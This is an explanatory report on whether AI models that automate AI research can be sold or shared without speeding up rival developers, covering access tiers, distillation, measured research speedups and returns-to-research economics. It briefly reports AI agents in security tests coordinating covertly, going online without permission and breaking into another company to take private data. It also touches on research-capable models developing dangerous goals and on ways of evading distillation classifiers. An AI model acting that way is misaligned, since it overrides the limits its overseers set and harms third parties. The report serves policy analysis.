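# Whether AI systems that automate AI research can be shared without spreading the acceleration of AI development

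## What does it mean to share an AI system that can do AI research?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop AI, including writing code, running experiments, and choosing and testing ideas. Frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable, already do a good part of their own research this way. A research-capable model is one that can do a substantial share of this work. A customer could use such a model to write accounting software, but could also use it to build AI faster, and perhaps to build a better version of the model itself. Deciding who may use it therefore affects how fast AI improves, and at which companies.

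### What AI research consists of

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, which engineers call its weights. Engineers start with weights that do nothing useful and use computers to adjust them gradually until the model does well on an enormous body of text and practice tasks. This process, called a training run, can take three months or more for a leading model, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026; "R&D" is research and development). To avoid spending months on a bad idea, researchers first test ideas in smaller experiments. These also use a lot of computing power, called experiment compute. Researchers must also collect, filter or generate data, and write a great deal of code to connect all of these steps.

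*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides AI research by job. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code, monitor running experiments for crashes, look for bugs and build datasets.

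AI systems have progressed furthest in the engineering part of AI research. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, as Anthropic acknowledges. One of its experiments gives a better idea of how people and AI systems divide the research. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents (copies of the model that work on their own for long stretches) an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores, compared with 23% for two human researchers in about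 a week. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

People still choose the problems, for now. According to the *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set priorities and judge which results to pursue. AI is taking on more of the work, though. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of the company's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

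None of this gives a sharp test for when a model can do AI research. Toner and colleagues count any use of AI that speeds up AI research as automation, from a coding assistant to a company whose AI runs the whole process. A developer that wanted to withhold "the ability to do AI research" would have to choose a cutoff on that scale, and most of the uses on it are ordinary programming.

### The software feedback loop

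Skill at AI research differs from, say, a talent for tax law because its output can improve the system that produced it. In Chan and colleagues' account, AI systems that are good at research add to a developer's research workforce, which then finds better training methods, better data and more efficient ways to run models. These advances make the next AI systems more capable and let the developer run more of them on the same chips, so the workforce grows again and the cycle repeats.

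This is the software feedback loop, so called because it needs no new hardware. AI can also help design better chips, but manufacturing them and building data centres takes years, whereas a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, one frontier developer's computers could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ.

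The loop may not keep speeding up. Easy discoveries run out, so each further step takes more work. Ideas have to be tested in experiments, which need chips and time that better software cannot supply. Some tasks may be hard to automate and hold up the rest. Anthropic has already seen this on a small scale, with its AI writing so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. Economists partly describe how these limits affect the loop with a number called the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is above 1 if the loop speeds up and below 1 if it fades.

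The loop works no matter who trained the model. A company with its own chips, data and staff can use a borrowed model in its own research. Without the weights, it cannot improve the borrowed model directly, but it can use it to build a better model of its own. Once that model is as good as the borrowed one, the company no longer needs to borrow.

### Ways to share, from most control to least

Developers first use every research-capable model inside the company, often before releasing it and sometimes instead of releasing it. Pistillo (2025) stresses in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that AI research is only one possible internal use of a model, but it is the one that matters here. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that outside customers get limited access to a company's sensitive data and infrastructure, while an internal system may get full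 access. A developer's own researchers can therefore get more out of a model than any customer could, even if both use the same one.

A company can share an AI system externally in many ways. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and a tension across them between concentrating power and limiting risk. If the concern is research speed, who gets access matters as well as how open the release is, so it helps to distinguish five forms of sharing.

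The narrowest form of sharing is access for outside evaluators or a government. In December 2024, the British AI Safety Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, one of many such tests that AISI lists. Evaluators learn what the model can do and how it misbehaves, and the developer gets an outside check. This spreads hardly any of the acceleration, because evaluators do not train frontier models. If the arrangement is voluntary, as AISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI has been, the developer can end it at any time, which is convenient for the developer but a weakness for the public.

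A developer can also open the model to vetted users, such as university scientists, safety researchers, and companies whose business it has checked. This is usually hosted access, where the model runs on the developer's computers and users send requests and receive answers. The developer can monitor requests, limit them, and cut users off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) attributes the general idea, "structured access", to Shevlane. Vetted users get the model's full help in their own field. How much this accelerates AI development depends on the vetting, since a university machine-learning laboratory could pass it and also does AI research.

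Most companies would not volunteer to give rivals' researchers hosted access to their models. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes requiring it. Once a developer uses a model internally, it would have to serve the model to researchers at other developers too. Of all possible recipients, rivals gain the most research speed, because they already have the chips, data and staff that the model needs to be useful. The developer loses its head start. It would still be technically able to cut off access, but a legal duty to share would forbid that. The essay gives an example of such a cutoff from August 2025, when Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI staff were using Anthropic's coding tool ahead of the launch of GPT-5.

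With public hosted access, anyone who pays (or, for many chatbots, anyone at all) can use the model. Developers sell most leading models this way, and some also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it a little further for their own needs. The developer earns money and the public gets the benefits, but rivals can use the model too unless the developer finds a way to keep them out. The developer can block all accounts, but to block only rivals it has to work out who is behind each account and what they are doing with the answers. In June 2026, Anthropic instead sold a research-capable model, Claude Fable 5, while withholding its help with AI research.

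The last way to share a model is to release its weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers and alter it without permission, including by training away its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 among its examples. Anyone with enough chips can benefit, though many people lack enough to run a very large model. The developer cannot undo the release, which *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) presents as the main contrast with closed models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives this irreversibility as the reason to take special care when choosing a release channel. Developers can watermark weights to trace copies, but a determined user can defeat the watermark. Open-weight models can also be highly capable. AISI found that recent ones performed about as well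 on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, though the gap may be different for AI research.

Withdrawing access, even where possible, only stops future help. A developer that cuts off a rival after six months can't take back the code, experimental results and better models the rival produced in that time. The rival may also have used distillation, training its own model on the system's outputs to copy some of its abilities. This would matter little for a model that helps people with their tax returns, but six months of access to a model that speeds up research may give the rival most of what it wanted.

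### The developer's dilemma

METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, found in November 2026 that the rate of AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled since October 2025, mostly through Anthropic's own use of AI, according to *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026). If a company similarly has a model that doubles the speed of its research, and its closest rival is six months behind, should the company sell access to the model?

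If the company keeps the model to itself, after a year it will have done research that would have taken two years at the old pace. Its rival will have done one year's worth, so the company's lead will have grown from six months to eighteen. Toner and colleagues warn that research could accelerate in secret inside a company, with the effects becoming visible only when the resulting systems start to operate outside it.

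Now suppose the company sells access and its rival gets the full doubling, which is a generous assumption. Both then do two years' worth of research in a year. The company's lead is still six months of work at the old pace, but the rival can now do that work in three months. Outsiders can see what the model does, and customers can use it. Two companies are also now doing research at double speed instead of one, and every other developer that buys access speeds up too.

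In this simple calculation, the leading company's own models improve equally fast whether or not it sells the system. Selling speeds up only everyone behind it, which is a narrower effect than speeding up AI development as a whole. But selling may also change the leader's pace. A closer rival may push it to hurry, and the revenue may buy it more chips, though chips that serve customers can't be used for research.

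Researchers disagree about whether companies will release AI models that can do AI research or keep them internal. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep these models internal and a fifth expected companies to release them. The most common reason they gave for keeping a model internal was to avoid speeding up competitors. The next was the shortage of chips, and one researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries. The main reason they gave for selling was that companies that raise billions from investors have to show revenue. Some expected companies to sell weaker versions and keep the best model internal. The sample was small and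 far from random (182 people were invited), so the interviews are better evidence about companies' possible reasons than about how likely each outcome is.

### Two claims to test

The first claim is that the ability to do AI research is uniquely dangerous to distribute. Other risky abilities, such as skill at hacking or knowledge of biological weapons, give a recipient one kind of dangerous power, while the ability to do AI research speeds up progress towards all of them. One researcher told Field and colleagues that "It just speeds up other threat models", and a similar idea came up in 18 of the 25 interviews. Developers take this concern seriously enough to give AI research its own category in their safety rules. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Google DeepMind's rules recommend high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

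The second claim is that this ability is uniquely dangerous for one company to keep to itself. Other companies can catch up with one that is very good at discovering drugs, but a company that alone has a model that speeds up AI research can use it to lengthen its lead, and then use the longer lead to lengthen it further. People in six of the interviews worried about this concentration of power, and one former frontier researcher feared a "winner-take-all" outcome in which the first company to have such a model controls the future of AI for good. Chan and colleagues add that companies, states and branches of government can check one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest.

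Both claims could be true, because the first compares sharing this ability with sharing others, and the second compares hoarding it with hoarding others. Nuclear weapons are arguably worse than usual on both counts, since few people want every state to have them or would be comfortable if only one did. If both claims hold, neither selling nor withholding is safe by default. The choice then depends on how much speed each recipient would gain, how far a lone holder would pull ahead, and whether some form of access in between would let outsiders see what is going on without speeding them up.

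Both could also be false. Some observers, as Toner and colleagues note, see the use of AI tools in research as mundane, much like the move from machine code to modern programming languages. If they are right, the feedback loop weakens over time, a lead in research tools is an ordinary commercial lead, and selling a research-capable model is like selling any other software.

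## How much faster would the recipients' research go?

A company that gets access to someone else's research-capable model can use it to do research, which speeds up the company's own projects. It can also copy the model by distillation, which moves the company forward once but doesn't make its researchers any faster. Either way, the company will probably gain less than the developer that built the model. How much less depends mainly on how many chips the company has.

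### Copying the model

In distillation, a company sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. It can do this without access to the stronger model's weights. The most useful answers include reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes out before its final answer, because the company's model can learn a method from them.

Copying a model lets a company skip experiments. A frontier developer may spend months finding out which training methods make a model good at, say, diagnosing a crashed training run. A rival with thousands of examples of the finished model doing that job can train on them instead of repeating the search. But the copy learns only the abilities that the rival's questions prompt the original to show, and imitation alone won't make the copy better than the original.

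Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard against distillation. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests, look for distillation attempts and for risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. Flagged requests go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user learns of the switch. Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted by Interconnects in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, reported early data in which more than 95% of sessions had no such fallback. That figure covers all the classifiers together, so it doesn't show how often they flagged distillation, and it doesn't count copying they missed.

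Anthropic has also complained loudly about distillation by Chinese companies. Interconnects, a newsletter whose writer builds AI models, finds the complaints "not transparent enough with the facts" to believe in full, partly because Anthropic hasn't explained why it can't simply stop the practice. The newsletter guesses that copiers may use tricks to make the model reveal its reasoning traces, and that a developer may be unable to block those tricks fully without making the model much less intelligent. If so, any company that sells access to a strong reasoning model is also selling some of the knowledge needed to build one. But the newsletter has no data to support this guess, and both parties have a stake. Anthropic would like protection from competitors, and the newsletter's writer had just learned that Fable 5 would limit its help with work like his. Neither the classifier figure nor the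 guess shows how many months of research a copied model saves, which is what one would need to know.

### What the companies have measured

The evidence on using a model as a researcher is much better, because frontier developers were the first to do it. But all their data describe their own staff, so the figures are closer to an upper limit on a customer's speedup than a forecast of it.

Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) suggested some reasons in a July 2026 note on Anthropic's researchers. AI may need more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing. It may also speed people up more than twentyfold on low-stakes code that nobody would otherwise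 have written and that is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. At those values, twenty times as much code is worth one to four times as much as the original amount of normal code.

Staff surveys don't settle how much AI speeds up research. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that their output was about four times what it would have been without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and judged that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size, the wording of its questions and the known difficulty of getting calibrated estimates from people of their own speed.

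AI leads 26% of Anthropic's research work, with people supervising only at a high level, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the AI's involvement on a six-step scale from none to full autonomy. No category reached full autonomy, but over 90% of the work was rated as collaboration or higher.

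One weakness is that Claude was grading Claude. A bigger one is that the share of tasks AI leads doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If the 26% took no time at all and everything else went at the old pace, the whole would finish only 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). The real gain could be larger, since AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, if the AI-led tasks were never what delayed the research.

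OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) concentrates on how much its researchers use AI. By mid-August, the research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of an AI agent running) for every workday of human labour. Experiments per active researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025. But an agent's running time isn't equivalent to a researcher's thinking time, and OpenAI points out that its available compute also grew over the same period. People still had to steer the agents, intervening at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents produced.

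OpenAI's spending figures matter more to a would-be customer. The median researcher by agent use was consuming over $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outsiders, and the researcher at the 90th percentile over $7,000. At 250 working days a year, that is over $150,000 for the median researcher and over $1.75 million for the one at the 90th percentile. A rival with 1,000 researchers would have to spend over $150 million a year for each of them to match the median, and unlike OpenAI it would pay list price.

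Benchmarks don't rely on self-reports, but they test a narrower skill. PostTrainBench gives an AI agent an open-weight model and ten hours on a single chip, and measures how much the agent can improve the model by further training. Clark reports in *Import AI 468* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9% in September 2025, Opus 4.6 scored 23.2% in March 2026 and Fable 5 scored 41.8%, against a human baseline of 51.1%. Clark, who works at Anthropic, expected AI to pass the baseline before the end of 2026.

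One of these results involves an actual recipient. The startup Intology built software called Locus around Claude Opus 5 and scored 44.7%, compared with 34.1% for Opus 5 alone. On a longer version of the test, using more than 4,000 chip-hours, Locus reached 51.6% and beat the human baseline. A company with good engineers can evidently get more research out of another company's model than the model produces alone, and more still with more chips. However, the test covers only one stage of AI development, and somebody else has already chosen the problem.

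The overall speedup is harder to establish, and accounts of it differ. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described a significant gain in research speed from AI, but less than a doubling. The private version, as quoted by Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report implied 1.97. The public wording was consistent with that figure, but readers would hardly have guessed it was so close to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

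METR followed with its own estimate on November 5, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and examined data on unreleased models. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the index had grown at 1.9 times its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

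That is the best available number, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. If so, reading about Anthropic's research would itself be a form of access. The index is also limited to well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far progress on them carries over to messier work.

Part of the recent doubling may also have a cause other than research by AI agents. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found that growth in the best score had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, at about the time developers began training models to reason at length. That new training method nearly doubled the pace before AI agents were doing much research. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the recent doubling comes on top of the earlier one. METR thinks non-AI factors probably influenced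 the speed-up in late 2025.

Some of Anthropic's doubling depends on models that customers can't buy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived and otherwise no change in pace. The data on internal models make the acceleration plain.

### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

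A one-time doubling matters much less than a doubling that leads to another. Economists study this with a formula for how fast software improves:

g = c·R^λ·S^(−β)

Here S is the level of AI software, for example how much ability a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing, and g is its growth rate. R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, but λ is lower if researchers get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. If β is 1, doubling S halves the growth rate for the same effort.

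If AI does all the research, better software lets a developer run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, so R grows in proportion to S. Substituting this into the formula gives g = (a constant)·S^(λ−β). As software improves, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows if λ is smaller. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β, so the dividing line is r = 1.

The value of r can be estimated from past growth rates. Suppose software has been growing at a steady rate g while research effort has been growing at a steady rate n. For g to stay steady, the speedup from extra effort (λ times n) has to cancel the slowdown from ideas getting harder to find (β times g). So r equals g divided by n, the number of times software doubles each time research effort doubles. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, made this comparison using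 the number of human researchers in the field for n and measures of efficiency for g. In image recognition, for example, the computing needed for a given result fell to an eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, halving every 15 months. They concluded that software had probably been growing faster than research effort, which would put r above 1.

Chan and colleagues take their figures from Ho and Whitfill (2025), whose central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then after about a year and a half progress is ten times as fast as it is today.

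That calculation is fragile, mostly for reasons its proponents give themselves. The 90% intervals for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which the loop fades. The estimates measure effort by counting the people who publish papers in a field, and the count depends on how one defines the field. They measure software by how little computing power it takes to train a model, while the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how little it takes to run one. Most seriously, the computing power available to researchers grew rapidly throughout the period. Some of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers may have come from the extra chips, in which case r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. A few errors make the estimates too low instead. For example, most leave out the large improvements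 made after the main training run.

The assumption that R grows along with S is the weak step for a recipient. A company that rents a model doesn't get a better rented model when its own software improves. Its research effort jumps once, when access begins, and then grows at the old rate while new ideas keep getting harder to find. With the average estimates above, the formula implies that a single doubling of effort eventually leaves software 1.39 doublings higher than it would have been, about six months of progress at the old pace, and that growth then returns to its old rate. The gain keeps compounding only if the seller keeps supplying better models or the recipient's own model becomes good enough to do the research.

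A company with a copy of the weights, by contrast, can make the model run on less compute, and each such improvement lets it run more AI researchers on the same chips. This immediately creates part of the feedback loop in which AI research speeds up further AI research.

### Why chips limit what access is worth

Access gives a company more labour, meaning more thinking, coding and analysis. Research also needs compute for experiments, which renting a model does not provide.

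A common simple assumption is that research speed equals the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. Both inputs then matter equally, and doubling the speed through labour alone takes four times as much labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used this rule to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if METR's estimate is right. Cotra works at METR but not on that assessment. AI progress comes partly from bigger training runs, which researchers don't speed up, so software progress has to go about 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Squaring that gives 4 to 9 times the labour. Cotra settled on roughly tenfold because new ideas have also become harder to find over the past months. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

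Other guesses about how much labour must be multiplied to double overall progress vary widely. METR's July note put it at around 3.5 times. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessed about 5 times, and took Anthropic's own statements to imply about 40, a figure it disputed. The disagreement is largely about how well labour can replace experiments, which matters a great deal to anyone buying labour.

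The main attempt to settle with data whether labour can replace computing power in AI research is a 2025 paper by Whitfill and Wu, which gave two conflicting results. If one counts the computing power that companies have for research, labour seems able to replace it, so plenty of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. If instead experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, because a small test reveals little about a huge model, labour seems unable to replace compute. Chan and colleagues conclude that the software feedback loop would not take off in this case. More efficient algorithms don't help by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion, so the experiments stay just as small relative to those runs.

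Which assumption is right depends on how well researchers can predict a large model's behaviour from small ones. They can already do this to some extent, but the data come from a time when people did the research, without millions of AI workers competing for the same chips. The 2026 evidence is indirect. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details. At OpenAI, a security restriction in August 2026 cut the chips that one class of reinforcement-learning work could use by 59%, and within a week researchers had shifted most of the freed capacity to other models. This quick reuse is what one would expect if compute were scarce. Both companies are among the best supplied in the world, so a bottleneck that is not apparent at Anthropic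 could still slow a rival with a fifth of the chips.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a leader has 5 units of experiment compute and a recipient has 1. The leader already uses its own model and has 10 units of labour, while the recipient has 1. Under the square-root rule, the leader's research speed is √(10 × 5) = 7.07 and the recipient's is √(1 × 1) = 1.

Access raises the recipient's labour tenfold, so its research goes √(10 × 1) = 3.16 times as fast as before. This is still only 45% of the leader's speed. Their combined speed rises 27%, from 8.07 to 10.23.

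The results depend heavily on how easily labour and compute are assumed to replace each other. In the top row of the table, the scarcer input alone sets the pace. The second and fourth rows use the standard economic formula for substitution between inputs, with an elasticity of 0.5 in the second row (they replace each other poorly) and 2 in the fourth (they replace each other easily).

| How well labour replaces compute | Recipient's speed-up | Share of leader's speed | Rise in the two speeds summed |
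|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | none | 20% | 0% |
| Poorly | 1.8 times | 27% | 11% |
| Square-root rule | 3.16 times | 45% | 27% |
| Easily | 4.3 times | 59% | 40% |

In the "poorly" row, even unlimited labour could at most double the recipient's speed. Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic result would put a recipient near the top of the table, and their optimistic one near the bottom.

The AI workers also need chips to run on, which the leader provides under hosted access. If serving the recipient took a tenth of the leader's experiment compute, the leader's speed would fall by 5% under the square-root rule and the sum would rise by 22%, unless the leader spent the fees on more chips. With open weights, the recipient has to run the model itself. If that took half its chips, it would speed up 2.2 times instead of 3.16 times. So releasing the weights, usually the more dangerous form of sharing,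 can at first give a rival with few chips a smaller boost than a subscription would.

A company that is behind mostly rediscovers what the leader already knows, though, so adding up the companies' speeds doesn't measure how fast the frontier moves. The gap between the leader and the recipient is a better measure of the race. Ideas are easier to find at a lower level of software, so a slower company falls behind only until its easier problems make up for its lower speed. If β is about 1 and both companies' research efforts grow at the same rate, the ratio of the recipient's software level to the leader's settles at the ratio of their research speeds. At one-seventh of the leader's speed, the recipient trails by 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months at 4.5 months per doubling. At 45%, it trails by about 5 months. On these assumptions, selling access cuts the leader's software lead by more than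 half without slowing the leader.

A recipient far from the frontier adds much less. If a university laboratory has a hundredth of the leader's compute and a tenth of the rival's original labour, a tenfold rise in labour still makes it 3.16 times as fast, but it reaches only 3% of the leader's speed and raises the total by 2%. Tenfold may be too low for so small a group, since it could rent as many AI workers as the rival does. It would then be ten times as fast as before and reach a tenth of the leader's speed, which could transform its own work but hardly be noticeable at the frontier. If labour can't replace compute, the laboratory gains nothing, because compute was already limiting its research.

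Such a laboratory, or a small company, might do better by distillation, since training on another model's answers takes far fewer chips than working out how to produce them. Distillation could bring its own model much of the way to the borrowed model's level. After that, the recipient would have to find further improvements itself, at the pace its chips allow.

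## Is the ability to do AI research more dangerous to hand out than other risky abilities?

Developers already refuse to sell some kinds of help, as Anthropic does with high-risk biology and hacking in Fable 5. Help with AI research may be more dangerous to sell than either, because it can lead to AI that is more capable in every area. Or it may be much less dangerous, because most buyers just want better software.

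### Biological weapons, hacking and AI research compared

| | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to intend harm? | Somebody who wants to kill many people | Usually an attacker | Nobody |
| Does harm take a separate act? | Yes, making the weapon and releasing it | Yes, breaking in and then stealing or damaging something | Yes, but other people may commit it much later |
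| Does a defender gain from the same help? | Yes, but slowly | Yes, about as fast as the attacker | Safety researchers do, perhaps less than developers |
| Can anyone undo the effect? | Not once a disease spreads | Partly | No, the recipient keeps the better model |
| Can the developer tell misuse from ordinary work? | Often | Sometimes | Hardly ever |

A catastrophe from a new biological weapon would take a chain of unlikely events, starting with a state or group trying to make one. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the estimates that Anthropic published in August. For each state or group that might try, Anthropic put the chance of an attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt produces something much worse than Covid at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody then uses it or lets it escape at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000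 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Ten such actors would give a range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the overall estimates that Anthropic cites. Mowshowitz thinks the numbers are too low, especially for accidents and for large states that expect to succeed.

An AI system that automates AI research can speed up AI development through ordinary use. A company buys access because it wants to do research, and that research is legal and has a fair chance of working. Safeguards against biological weapons exist to stop a rare event that could kill millions, while safeguards against AI research would have to stop an everyday activity that does an unknown amount of harm.

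Hacking is somewhere in between. It usually takes an attacker with a motive, but Chan and colleagues describe a case without one. OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its agents security tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to obtain private information.

A better AI model isn't harmful in itself, so AI research can lead to disaster only through some later event. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* describes three possibilities. An authoritarian government could build up a self-reinforcing lead in AI and turn it into military power and surveillance. AI models that do most of the research could develop dangerous goals. Progress could become so fast that many risks arrive together. The researchers whose work made any of these possible might not have taken part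 in the harm or had any warning of it.

AI may help defenders more in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured, shipped and given to people one at a time, so AI could speed up the threat more than the remedy. Hacking is mostly digital, so attackers and defenders could both work at the speed of AI. In AI research, the obvious response to a rival speeding up is to speed up too, which adds to the acceleration. Safety researchers are the nearest equivalent of defenders, and the most disputed part of the subject is whether they gain as much as everyone else.

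The effects of AI research are also unusually hard to reverse if the recipient has the weights. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) states, "Leaked AI systems can continue to become more capable after they are leaked". A stolen model that can do AI research could help improve itself, whereas one that knows a lot of virology will know about as much in two years unless somebody improves it.

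Telling misuse from ordinary work is difficult even in biology. Anthropic screens requests for signs of known biological weapons and vets users who need an exemption. As of February, it had not extended this screening to everything that might help with new kinds of weapon, because doing so could hold back useful life sciences research. It wasn't sure that any way of making that risk very low would be worth the drawbacks. AI research is harder to screen because a request to clean a dataset or fix a slow training program looks the same whether it comes from a hospital or a rival frontier AI company, and neither is doing anything objectionable.

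### Why it might be worse

The ability to do AI research can be used to improve all the others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's main safety policy, says one reason to test for this ability specifically is that it could make every other threat in the policy "develop very quickly". Anthropic's February report adds that the value at stake from automated research, in AI and other key fields, could be a multiple of that in any other threat it covers.

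A developer can make a model more dangerous without intending to. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites an experiment in which Kaunismaa and colleagues trained open-weight models on a frontier model's answers about chemistry. The frontier model had safeguards, but the open-weight models still got better at dangerous chemistry. Dangerous skills are often close to useful ones, so a company that trains a model to be a better chemistry assistant may also make it better at helping people make poisons.

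Sharing also gives governments less time to prepare. Clymer and colleagues argue that society's defences depend on the time between a frontier developer's warning about a dangerous ability and malicious or careless people getting hold of it. If the rival in the worked example, with a fifth of the leader's chips, is careless or its models leak, giving it access shortens that time by about eight months.

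Sharing the ability to do AI research can create risk even if everyone who gets it behaves responsibly. A well-run company could buy access, test its models thoroughly and publish the results. But if ten such companies each move a little faster, there is less time to study each generation of models before the next one arrives. Safeguards designed to catch bad actors are poorly suited to this risk.

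Some of the people who build these systems seem to agree that the problem is special. Clark describes a 2026 statement whose signatories include the chief executive of Anthropic and chief scientists and cofounders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their commercial interest in moving fast makes the request more credible, though asking for the means to slow down is a smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

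### Anthropic's section on acceleration

Recipients may also build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Anthropic applied this argument to itself in section 6.1 of its February report, "Acceleration dynamics". Most of the report covers the direct risks of Anthropic's models, which the company rated as low or very low. Section 6.1 covers the indirect risk that Anthropic, by building strong models, helps other companies build them sooner.

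Even if its own safeguards worked, Anthropic wrote, "we may be accelerating other AI developers in building powerful AI systems" with similar risks, and those developers might not have "commensurate safeguards". It listed several ways it could speed them up. Other developers may distil its models, which its terms of service forbid. They may benefit from leaked secrets, or learn how to improve their own models by studying Anthropic's. Anthropic's commercial success may draw more investment into AI, and its orders for computing power may lead suppliers to build more.

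This list leaves out the most direct way, which is for a rival to use Claude as a researcher, even though Anthropic said in the same report that it expected some other frontier developers to be among the heavy users of Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model. According to Mowshowitz, the August report adds rivals who use Claude to develop AI in breach of the terms of service.

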